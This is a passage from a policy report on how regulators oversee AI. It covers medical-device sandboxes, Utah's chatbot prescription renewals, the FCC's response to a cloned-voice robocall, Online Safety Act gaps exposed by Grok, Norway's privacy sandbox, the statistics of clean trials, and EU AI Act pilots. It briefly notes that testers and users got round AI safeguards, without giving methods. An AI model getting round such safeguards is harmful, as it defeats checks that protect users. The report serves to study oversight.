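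Such a plan nearly solves the problem Upstart had, because the regulator agrees in advance on a test that later versions must pass. It works best for a narrow task like Safe Summarisation's, where people can check the summaries against the patient's record. Even here, the team found that replacing the underlying model could be a minor or a major change, depending on whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned in the same way. They also found that a language model wasn't good enough to be the only judge of the summaries.

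The other four products raised questions about evidence and updates:

- DeepX AI sorts skin lesions by their risk of cancer. Its workshop considered letting doctors confirm fewer of its results. That might not change the software at all, but it would change the risk to patients. The workshop also discussed how to find and correct worse performance on darker skin when British data are scarce.
- Eye2Gene detects genetic eye diseases. These are so rare that its maker may have too few patients to tell whether the software is getting worse.
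- PANProfiler Colorectal examines tissue for cancer. An update improved its results without changing its purpose or risk, but guidance did not make clear whether the update counted as significant.
- Octopath found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining supported a high proportion of its findings. If the software sees things that pathologists miss, agreement with pathologists is a poor measure of its accuracy.

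### What has changed in Britain

Participants liked the Airlock and praised its open discussions, according to Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase. But Woodnewton also heard persistent complaints that the discussions had not yet produced clear guidance for everyone else.

The clearest legal change under way is in draft regulations that would formally allow plans for future product changes. The government published them while the MHRA was writing its report on the second phase. The Airlock provided detailed examples, but the idea didn't originate there, since the MHRA had already published principles for such plans. The draft covers only products that an approved body assesses, a large gap that leaves out Class I software and general laboratory diagnostics such as PANProfiler.

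The MHRA has also issued guidance on AI tools that listen to consultations. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under this guidance, tools intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The guidance gives companies a clear answer, but it depends on the maker's intentions, and the TORTUS test found that a model can depart from them. A hospital that buys such a tool must do much of the checking itself.

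The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, made broader proposals in September 2026. It wants staged authorisation for new AI, in which a model would start under close supervision and be allowed wider use based on its record. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The commission also asked for continuous monitoring, a clearer definition of a medical device, and fines for companies that break the rules.

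It was particularly concerned about Class I, where many makers of AI software place their own products. Experts advising the Airlock had pointed out that nobody verifies the intended purpose when a Class I product enters the market. Yet the stated purpose determines how much checking the product gets. The government has promised a formal response to the commission.

The health department is funding the Airlock with £3.6 million over three years from April 2026 (MHRA, 2026). The third phase opened to applicants on 6 October and focuses on monitoring devices after sale, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. Academics and companies that don't make devices can now apply too.

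### When a general chatbot gives medical advice

In the United States, Congress excluded certain software that supports health professionals' decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The FDA relaxed its reading of this exclusion in January 2026. It had previously expected such software to offer several options, but now it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

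The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products at the same time. A wristband that estimates blood pressure, for example, can count as a wellness product if its maker offers the reading only for general wellness, not for diagnosing or treating disease.

Neither the exclusion for decision support nor the one for wellness products clearly covers a chatbot that tells a patient what illness she has, because the first applies to software for professionals and diagnosis is not a wellness use. But device rules apply only if the chatbot is intended for a medical purpose. American regulations let the FDA infer intent from a product's design and marketing as well as from its maker's words, so a disclaimer isn't a complete defence. The MHRA similarly tells manufacturers that they can't rely on disclaimers alone.

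A woman who wants to know why she is tired might upload her blood test to an app sold for interpreting such tests. The app's maker needs evidence that the interpretations are right and must watch for harm. She may get the same answer, from the same underlying model, by using a general chatbot whose terms rule out medical use, but the chatbot's developer probably has none of these duties under device law. If the chatbot's answer is wrong, she might complain to a consumer regulator or sue, but a health regulator may never hear of it.

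A regulator would have a stronger case against a chatbot's separate health service than against its general version, because the developer designed and advertised the health service for health questions. In March 2026 Microsoft and Amazon announced health products, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DHInsights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026). Some of these may combine the features that changed people's minds about Numan's product, such as personal health data and a memory of earlier conversations. However, the Airlock did not settle when a language model's answer amounts to a diagnosis, and regulators will need to settle that before they can draw the line consistently.

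When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any such product, but patients were already using general chatbots. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) notes that these tools typically weren't designed for mental health care and lack clinical validation. In Britain, 37% of adults have used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, according to research that the MHRA cited when it launched its mental health Airlock on 23 November 2026.

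That sandbox is a joint project with NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments are worth using. It will study how to evaluate mental health products that use AI. The agency acknowledges that some chatbots people already use may be medical devices and others may not. Companies that regard their product as a general assistant have little reason to apply, so the sandbox could easily miss the chatbots with the most users.

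### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than either national regulator by letting a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. A company called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there this way early in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reported that Utah is the first American state to allow this. One aim is to ease a shortage of clinicians, according to Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*.

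State and federal law don't ordinarily let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the state's requirements for a trial, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The trial depends on the FDA not intervening, because a state can't waive federal law.

The state and the company announced several safeguards. The chatbot may only renew existing prescriptions, and only for about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the chatbot handles that class on its own, and it must pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI.

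Restricting the chatbot to renewals removes much of the risk, since a clinician has already chosen the drug. The review of 250 renewals is less reassuring, because even if doctors found no serious errors, the true serious error rate could be as high as about 1.2%. Dangerous drug interactions may be rarer than that and still harm many people once the chatbot handles thousands of renewals.

Doctronic's evidence from before the trial has a different weakness, because it covers urgent care rather than prescription renewals. The company reported that its AI had chosen the same treatment as doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Urgent care involves a new complaint, whereas a renewal requires noticing changes since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys.

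Constantin reports that Utah's medical board wants the trial halted. The state's AI office is therefore running it against the wishes of the board that knows medical practice best. The board may be protecting its profession as well as patients, and the office has its own reasons to want the trial to succeed. Utah could help settle the dispute by comparing chatbot renewals with doctors' renewals for similar patients, counting missed drug interactions, hospital visits and prescriptions that a doctor would have stopped. It should also count the patients who would otherwise have run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment.

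## What has oversight of telecoms and online communications shown?

Communications regulators can quickly trace a phone call or question a social media company because they have legal powers over the companies involved. They have had much less power over the developers whose AI models generated the voice on the call or the picture in the post. Telecoms regulators also ran supervised trials before these were called sandboxes, and a mobile payment service in Kenya was an early example of a product that fell under two regulators at once.

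### Trials on the radio spectrum

A radio transmitter can interfere with others on the same frequency, so an engineer usually needs permission to test a new one outdoors. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, grants temporary trial licences on the condition that the trial does not disrupt other users.

One British trial meets a strict test of regulatory learning. In 2013 and 2014 Ofcom ran a pilot of devices that transmit in the gaps between television channels, known as white spaces. Each device first checked an online database for the frequencies free at its location and the power it could use. Engineers measured the effect on television reception and wireless microphones. Ofcom adjusted its draft limits based on these measurements, and since the end of 2015 such devices have not needed individual licences. Ofcom learned a good deal about the technology, but few companies went on to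 use it. Ofcom's question was also easier to answer than those most sandboxes face, because engineers can measure interference.

Colombia's communications regulator, the CRC, created a sandbox in 2020 in which operators can test services with some of the CRC's rules relaxed. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the government set up sandboxes for telecoms. No known evaluation of either scheme compares participants with similar companies outside it, as economists have done for the FCA's sandbox, so the schemes' effect on companies and consumers is unknown.

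### A phone company that moved money

In March 2007 Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, launched a payment service called M-Pesa. A customer gives cash to a shopkeeper acting as Safaricom's agent, who credits the same amount to her phone. She can send the money to another phone user, who can collect it in cash from a nearby agent. Within two years, millions of people were using M-Pesa, many of them without bank accounts.

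Kenya's communications regulator licensed Safaricom's network but had no responsibility for the safety of customers' money. The Central Bank of Kenya supervised banks, but Safaricom was not a bank, and the country had no law on electronic payments by other companies. Rather than make Safaricom wait for such a law, the central bank studied the design of its payment service and sent a letter of no objection. Safaricom would keep customers' money in a trust account at a commercial bank and could not lend it, so the central bank considered that it was not taking deposits as a bank does.

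This arrangement dealt well with the most obvious danger, that customers would be unable to get their cash back. The central bank could check for this by comparing total M-Pesa balances with the money in the trust account. When the finance ministry asked for an audit in late 2008, amid complaints from banks, the central bank reported that the service was safe. Parliament passed a payments law in 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014.

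Regulators paid less attention to competition. Safaricom's agents could not work for rival services until the competition authority intervened in 2014, and customers of different networks could not easily send money between their mobile accounts until 2018. The central bank had been watching for missing money and the communications regulator for network problems, so neither was looking for exclusive contracts with the shopkeepers who worked as agents.

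The central bank also had a lot of leverage over Safaricom, a single company with a Kenyan licence whose customers' money was in a Kenyan bank. A regulator trying to oversee a foreign AI developer in the same way may not have comparable leverage.

### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, found in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) that a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and an acquaintance produced the voice for $150, using software from ElevenLabs. Kramer arranged for the 9,581 calls to display a phone number linked to a former state Democratic chair, who was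 running a campaign in support of Biden.

Finding the caller was fairly easy because each company in the chain knew who had passed it the calls. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for some of these calls. Lingo named Life Corp., whose reply to a subpoena led investigators to Kramer. The reply was dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls.

The next day the FCC released a ruling on AI voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids many calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that an AI-generated voice is artificial in this sense. Callers who use one therefore need consent, must identify themselves and, if they are selling something, must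 offer a way to opt out of further calls.

The FCC had opened its inquiry only the previous November, and the ruling took effect on release. The FCC could move this fast because Congress had restricted a type of call without specifying the technology behind it. Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed the FCC's reading of the law.

The ruling changed less than its timing suggests, because Kramer's message was a recording and the 1991 law applies to recordings whether a person or a computer supplied the voice. It matters more for AI that holds a conversation. A company might have argued that such software was equivalent to a live human agent and therefore exempt, but the FCC ruled that argument out.

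### Who paid for the calls

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024) points out that the FCC did not use the 1991 law against him or Lingo. The content of a call doesn't matter under the Truth in Caller ID Act, though the FCC noted that a cloned voice can be further evidence of intent. A human impressionist calling from the same false number would have been just as liable, and the act would not have applied if Kramer had displayed his own number, however convincing the voice was.

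Lingo settled for $1 million. Kramer never gave the FCC a substantive reply to the proposed fine, and CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reported that he did not intend to pay the FCC. The jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued, among other things, that the message didn't include Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate in the primary. Five months later, a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear in a lawsuit brought by the League of Women Voters. He told the AP that he wouldn't pay that either.

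The difference between Lingo and Kramer probably has a lot to do with how much each needed the regulator's goodwill. A carrier has to deal with the FCC for as long as it stays in business, while a political consultant can ignore its letters and wait for somebody to sue.

ElevenLabs faced no penalty in the case. The FCC's order mentions the company only as the source of the software, and the duties in the AI ruling fall on callers. But the developer of a voice model can take steps that no carrier can, such as checking that a person has agreed to have their voice cloned or refusing to imitate well-known politicians, and these could stop a fake before anyone places a call.

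It doesn't follow that the FCC should regulate voice models. The same software can narrate audiobooks or speak for patients who have lost their voices, and a telephone regulator knows little about either. But no other federal agency was clearly responsible for the problem. According to a statement attached to the FCC ruling, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had just run a competition for ways to guard against harmful voice cloning. A competition can produce useful tools but doesn't require developers to use them.

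### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

In 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which added online safety to Ofcom's duties and requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users. *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (Hersey, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, told Parliament that existing regulation covered AI sector by sector and asked members to point out any gaps. Eight days later, Ofcom published an explanation of the law that described a large gap.

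The Act applies to user-to-user services, which let people share content with each other; search services, which search more than one website or database; and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple sources, and it can't generate pornography.

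Much of what a chatbot produces falls outside the Act, even when the chatbot itself is covered. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot about methods of suicide. If the chatbot searches the web and builds its answer from the results, the answer may count as search content, and the provider would then have duties about it. Those duties don't apply if the model produces the same words from its training and the teenager can't share them with other users of the service, although she would have no reason to notice the difference.

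Medical device rules depend heavily on what a maker says its product is for, whereas the Online Safety Act depends on how the service works. Either approach can place two products that pose the same danger under different rules.

The rules on pornography give Ofcom a narrower way to regulate chatbots. According to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*, services that provide pornography must use highly effective age checks, and in January 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Novi, which runs a chatbot that plays companion characters, had complied. Age checks can keep children away from some chatbots, but they do little to control what those chatbots tell adults.

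### Grok on X and Grok on its own

The gap became a public problem within weeks. At the start of 2026, there were widespread reports that people were using the chatbot Grok, developed by xAI, through its account on the social network X to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok was also available as a separate service.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) noted in an update to its announcement that X had reported measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people. Authorities in several countries were asking questions by then, so X's response can't be attributed to Ofcom alone. Still, X responded within days to a regulator that could fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

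On 3 February, however, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images with the standalone Grok service, because of the way the Act applied to chatbots. It could demand answers from xAI and consider whether the company had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. If someone made an illegal image with standalone Grok and then posted it on X, X had duties to deal with the post, but xAI had no duties under the main part of the Act for generating the image.

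On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, announced an investigation of both X and xAI that covers the development of Grok as well as its use. The office can do this because data protection law applies to personal data in every industry, whether Grok is a search engine or a social network. But it is only investigating whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images made from it.

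Ofcom's investigation of X has moved slowly. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices it controlled, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom also found that some accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on X under certain conditions, and X changed its system as soon as Ofcom raised the problem. In October, after that change, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children, without reaching findings on it, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case had by then been open for nine months without even a provisional decision.

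Informal pressure on X has therefore produced results much sooner than formal enforcement, partly because Ofcom has to follow a fair process. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Ofcom telling a House of Lords committee that it must consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond. Smith, a lawyer who has long written about internet law, thinks delay was likely from the start because the scheme required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents. Some of those safeguards are worth keeping, since Ofcom is deciding what people may say and see online, but a model can change many times in nine months.

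### A new power to cover chatbots

By March 2026 the government had acknowledged, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The two ministers proposed a power to bring unregulated AI services into the Act by regulations, without passing another full Act of Parliament. They argued that this would let the government consult on new risks and then move quickly.

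Critics objected to the breadth of the power. It would let ministers rewrite any part of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated material, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. Within three years, the Act's original definitions were failing to cover a major kind of service, which is a good argument for flexibility. But Parliament can't amend regulations line by line as it can a bill, so it has less control over how far ministers extend rules about online speech.

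Parliament agreed to the power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Act also makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a "nudification" tool, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nude ones (Stephenson Harwood, *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*). The new offences on generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). These offences are easier to apply to a product built for abuse than to a general image model that produces abusive pictures only when users get round its safeguards.

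The government has yet to use its power over chatbots. On 8 December 2026 it opened a seven-week consultation on how to do so, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) describes a proposed new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, and reports that ministers want views on how to close the gap in the law, not whether to. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service generates illegal material.

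Even on this timetable, the first duties to fill the gap will come more than a year after Ofcom described it. The FCC took less than three months to apply its law to AI voices because the wording already covered them.

Ofcom will also need new ways of finding harm. Outsiders can see and report many of the posts on a social network, but a chatbot talks to one person in private, often for hours, which DCMS acknowledges makes harm harder for regulators to spot. Testing from its own accounts, as Ofcom planned for Grok, would help it find harmful pictures that a single prompt can produce. Such testing would probably work less well for a chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm only after weeks of conversation with a vulnerable user.

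The proposed duties concern illegal content. A chatbot that tells a customer the wrong penalty for an early withdrawal, or a patient the wrong dose, usually produces no illegal content. Even with full authority to enforce these duties, Ofcom could therefore lack the power to make the chatbot's developer correct the mistake.

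## Do regulators learn from sandboxes?

Supporters argue that regulators learn about new technology from sandboxes, regardless of what the firms gain. The best evidence comes from Norway, where the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox for AI projects since 2021. Its staff learned a good deal, mostly about how the law applies, and passed some of it on to lawmakers. Evidence that any rule changed as a result is much harder to find. A short trial also reveals very little about rare harms, which can become numerous once millions of people use a model.

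### From a trial to a changed rule

Learning from a trial takes four steps. The trial must yield evidence about something the regulator didn't know. Staff must understand that evidence, which with AI usually takes engineers as well as lawyers. Someone must record what they learned and share it with people who weren't involved, often including other authorities. Then the regulator, or whoever else controls the rule, must change the rule, the guidance or how it supervises firms.

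Ofcom's pilot of white-space devices went through all four steps, which was easier because Ofcom both ran the pilot and set the limits. Data protection authorities are in a harder position. Their sandboxes admit AI tools from hospitals, schools and the police, but other bodies set many of the rules that govern those tools.

Colombia may offer a complete example of a regulator learning from a sandbox. Its data protection authority set up a sandbox to show how companies could build privacy into AI products from the start. In 2024 the authority issued its first guidelines on AI and personal data, which require stronger anonymisation and detailed records of how a system was designed. The sandbox contributed to the guidelines, but determining how much would require tracing particular requirements back to particular trials.

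In France, the CNIL's advice on generative AI also came out of a sandbox, following its work with the employment service. What the CNIL taught others is clearer than what it learned itself. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office runs a sandbox and two lighter services, one that answers novel questions within 15 working days and one that mentors groups of innovators. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a paper by a business-backed think tank, describes these services without naming any guidance that the office changed after a trial.

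### What Norway's data protection authority learned

Datatilsynet had run 16 sandbox projects by the end of 2024, most for three to six months. Paul and Åm (2025) studied them in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, using project documents and interviews with three officials. A project manager typically spends half their time on a project, with help from two colleagues such as a lawyer and a technologist. Datatilsynet looks for questions that many organisations share, an aim one official described as "helping many by helping one". It relaxes no rules, and it publishes a detailed exit report on each project.

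In one project, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology wanted to know how public bodies could lawfully use Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a language model and can read the emails and documents its user can access. The university mapped 15 typical administrative processes and chose three uses that other public bodies would recognise: gathering information for official papers, writing meeting notes, and handling cases by email. It then gave 15 users full access.

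Problems appeared even though the users had carefully tidied their files. If a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements on health grounds, Copilot would also receive the health data. It could also create sensitive information that nobody had written down, for example by assessing how people in a meeting felt. Datatilsynet recommended that organisations spell out the privacy consequences, map the data they hold, and limit the tasks they give Copilot. The university decided against full deployment. These findings were evidence about a general-purpose product, but the advice covered what an organisation should do before switching Copilot on, not how Microsoft should build it.

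The evidence is mixed on whether staff understood what they saw. Datatilsynet hired consultants to evaluate its sandbox. In *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), staff said the whole authority now knew much more about AI, including colleagues who had never worked on a project. Staff also said they felt more confident speaking publicly about language models such as ChatGPT. But staff were judging their own progress, and the consultants looked only briefly at effects inside the authority.

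The consultants were less impressed by Datatilsynet's technical knowledge. It couldn't match the engineering expertise of some participants, and couldn't give adequate technical advice to those who had none. Officials acknowledged that they sometimes focused on settling legal questions when a technical change might have solved the problem.

The legal lessons could be precise. In the case of Simplifai, a company whose tool sorted and archived public bodies' correspondence, Datatilsynet concluded that an organisation may have a legal basis for using AI to archive emails without having one for letting the algorithm keep learning from them. Other organisations can apply that distinction without joining a sandbox.

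Datatilsynet found it harder to share the lessons than to write them down. In January 2023 it published a report on transparency about algorithms, a problem that had come up in several projects. This is probably the closest Norway has come to turning experience from trials into advice for everyone. But exit reports varied in depth and took a long time to approve. The newsletter grew from just over 100 subscribers to about 600, and outside experts told Stenstadvold and colleagues that the sandbox mostly reached people who already followed the authority, whom they called "menigheten" (the congregation). Datatilsynet counted its articles and events but did little to find out who used them.

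Some lessons did reach lawmakers. A participant told the consultants that Datatilsynet had given input on a regulation after the participant's project, and Paul and Åm report that sandbox lessons appear in the authority's responses to consultations on proposed laws. Neither study identifies a legal provision that changed because of a sandbox lesson. Officials also hoped that knowing how AI systems handle data would help inspectors ask better questions, but they had no example of this yet.

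### Lessons that went nowhere

NAV, Norway's welfare administration, wanted to develop an AI tool to help manage meetings about people on sick leave. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis for using the population's data this way and recommended that the law provide one. When Paul and Åm wrote their study, no one appeared to have acted on the recommendation, which surprised officials given NAV's size and political influence. One of them said, "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project."

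The first three steps had worked, but the authority couldn't take the fourth alone. And it isn't obvious that the fourth should have succeeded, because the public might not want NAV to have that power. A reasoned decision to leave the law unchanged would also have used the evidence, but apparently nobody made one.

Another Norwegian project stopped because of rules under a different ministry. The expert who described this case to Stenstadvold and colleagues suggested talking to the responsible authority at the start of a project and sending it the final report. This would take little effort, and it would often be necessary for a model used in many sectors.

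Allen cites research by the law professor Doug Sarro on Canada's provincial securities regulators, who used sandbox arrangements to oversee crypto trading platforms, in some cases long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after it had harmed customers badly enough to attract public attention. If that is right, close contact with the platforms did little to help regulators notice unfamiliar risks, though that is one of a sandbox's main purposes.

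### The firms that never apply

A sandbox may give a regulator a misleading picture of the industry, even if the regulator learns a lot from each trial. Allen points out that sandboxes contain only firms that asked to join. A firm has no reason to apply if it designed its product to comply with existing law, or if it believes the law doesn't cover it, as with developers of general chatbots who say their products aren't medical devices. The regulator then selects from the applicants, often without well-established criteria.

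Norway's experience supports this argument. Datatilsynet chose four of 25 applicants in its first round and four of 21 in its second, and it excluded projects that were clearly illegal. Of the 16 projects, 13 had some connection to the public sector. Officials hadn't intended this, but large public bodies had the staff and expertise to take part. One participant told the consultants that bigger companies could be wary of talking to the authority. A regulator relying on this group would learn much more about careful public bodies than about companies that prefer to avoid it.

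Whether it matters that sandbox participants volunteer depends on what the regulator wants to learn. To find out where a law is unclear, it should talk to organisations with unclear cases, and those are the ones that volunteer. To find out how many firms break the law, it needs inspections, complaints or a random sample. A sandbox can't replace any of these, and it competes with enforcement for staff. In 2023 Datatilsynet had 68 employees and more than 4,200 new cases, and it carried out 119 inspections. One official told Paul and Åm that working on the sandbox meant leaving some enforcement undone, even though the government had provided extra money for the sandbox.

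Allen also doubts that regulators need to relax rules to learn. She reasons that if firms benefit mainly from the guidance they get in a sandbox, regulators probably do much of their learning by giving that guidance, which they could also do through an innovation hub. The UN–Cambridge review of financial sandboxes suggested the same. Norway's experience partly supports this view, because Datatilsynet's staff learned without relaxing any rules. Officials there even doubted that regulators would learn as much from sandboxes that granted exemptions.

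But Datatilsynet did far more than answer questions. A lawyer at an advice office might have guessed that Copilot would read sensitive emails, but the regulator needed access to a working system to see which administrative tasks would expose them and how much exposure would remain after files were tidied. No study has compared what a regulator learns from a hub and from a sandbox on the same subject, so Allen's claim that advice may teach as much is plausible but untested.

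Scholars who favour experimental regulation reply that waiting for better evidence has drawbacks too, and that an early lesson from an unrepresentative group of firms is better than a thorough one years later. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, observed in 2023 that parts of the EU's AI Act, first proposed in April 2021 before ChatGPT existed, were already out of date while legislators were still considering it. A regulator can adjust a sandbox much faster than a parliament can amend a law.

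*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that some legal uncertainty is useful. A law may require an AI system to be robust without saying which test it must pass. Engineers, lawyers and regulators then have to work out together what the requirement means for a real product, and fixing the answer too soon would cut that process short. This is a good argument for trying out draft standards before adopting them. The case for uncertainty is weaker for firms that never take part in the discussion, because they can exploit the uncertainty while it lasts.

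The OECD, in its 2023 paper on AI sandboxes, called for technical expertise among regulators and cooperation between authorities. These would have helped in Norway, where staff lacked engineering knowledge and one project conflicted with another ministry's rules, but they would not bring in the firms missing from sandboxes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. CIPL wants more sandboxes, but recommends lighter tools when a regulator mainly wants to understand a market and doesn't need a live experiment. It also warns that lessons may go unused if a regulator only publishes exit reports. Even if a question needs a live test, it is a weak reason to set up a sandbox when the regulator can't act on the answer.

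### How much a clean trial can rule out

Suppose a trial covers *n* uses of an AI tool and none of them causes serious harm. If every use has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, and the uses are independent of one another, the probability of a clean trial is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the upper limit on the harm rate is the value of *p* at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

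(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

A thousand uses without harm therefore rule out only harm rates above 0.3%. If the tool has a flaw that harms one use in 10,000, the chance that it shows up in the trial is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, so the regulator would probably see no harm. Over 100 million uses, the same flaw would cause about 10,000 harms.

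| Clean uses in the trial | Highest harm rate not excluded | Harms at that rate in 100 million uses | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 95% |

The third column gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean trial, and the true rate may be far lower. But a regulator who wants to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean uses, many more than a sandbox usually provides.

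Real trials tend to be less informative than the formula suggests. If 15 people make 1,000 requests, many will be similar, so they count for fewer than 1,000 independent uses. Reviewers may also miss harm. If they catch only half of the serious errors, the upper limit after 1,000 apparently clean uses doubles to 0.6%. The limit also applies only to uses like those in the trial. A tool that did well with trained staff at a careful public body may do worse with anxious customers at a company that wouldn't have volunteered for a trial.

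When a developer updates a model, the old results count only if the new version behaves the same way, and the regulator doesn't know whether it does. Without some other reason to trust the new version, the regulator has to start counting again. A developer that updates its model every month would need 30,000 new clean uses a month to keep excluding a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

Computers can easily rerun a large set of stored questions after each update, and a plan for future changes, like the one NHS England tested in the AI Airlock, can require this. These tests are good at catching known faults that return, but much worse at catching faults that nobody has thought to write a question about.

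Small trials are still worth running to find common problems. Copilot's access to health information in emails would come up in almost any university, so a trial with 15 users was enough to reveal it. To find rare harms, regulators have to rely on monitoring after launch and combining reports from many places.

Suppose 100 organisations in different sectors each run a 1,000-use trial of the same model, which has the one-in-10,000 flaw. About 90 of them will see nothing. Most of the other ten or so will see a single harm, which they could easily dismiss as bad luck. Together they would have about ten harms in 100,000 uses, enough for an investigator to look for a common cause. But somebody has to collect the reports, and the organisations have to describe the harms in comparable terms.

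### Measuring learning under the EU's AI Act

Regulatory learning is one of the stated aims of the sandboxes in the EU's AI Act, and researchers have started to work out how it might happen. So far they have produced frameworks and a few small pilots, but no data on whether regulators learn more than they would have without a sandbox.

Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, set out who could learn what from whom, and suggest that authorities share their findings as open data. This is difficult because so many bodies are involved. In Ireland, they report, ten agencies and departments enforce the 20 existing product laws that overlap with the AI Act, and another nine bodies protect fundamental rights. What one of them learns about an AI model could matter to most of the others.

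Deckenbrunnen and colleagues divide the same system into three levels. Companies at the bottom produce evidence as they try to comply, and the European Commission at the top can change the rules. One company's experience is too little evidence to prompt a change, so regulators, standards organisations and advisory bodies in the middle have to collect and combine the evidence. This plausibly explains where lessons might get lost, but the researchers haven't measured how many do.

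*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal, and its name stands for map, assess, report, learn and adapt. An organisation turns a legal requirement into something it can test, tests it and reports the results. Authorities combine the lessons from many reports and adapt their guidance or rules. The researchers, one of whom works at the Commission's AI Office, tried the approach on two products.

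The first was Berry, a customer service chatbot at the Luxembourg bank BIL. Bank staff helped expand a list of sensitive characteristics, such as country of origin, from seven to 11, and wrote more than 100 test cases in English, French and German. Thousands of test runs found no open discrimination. However, Berry's safety filter sometimes blocked a question that mentioned one community but allowed an equivalent question about another, so the bank decided to adjust the chatbot. Other companies' chatbots probably have the same fault, but the AI Act requires formal reports mainly for serious incidents, so a bank that found it privately could fix it without telling anyone.

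The second, a tool from the Italian start-up Covenance, uses AI agents to help companies assess privacy risks. Covenance took part in a pilot of EUSAiR, an EU project that helps countries prepare their sandboxes. Legal experts stood in for the national authority. The tool performed differently in English, Italian and French, and testers could initially get round its safeguards. Covenance added safeguards and agreed to test in every language it serves.

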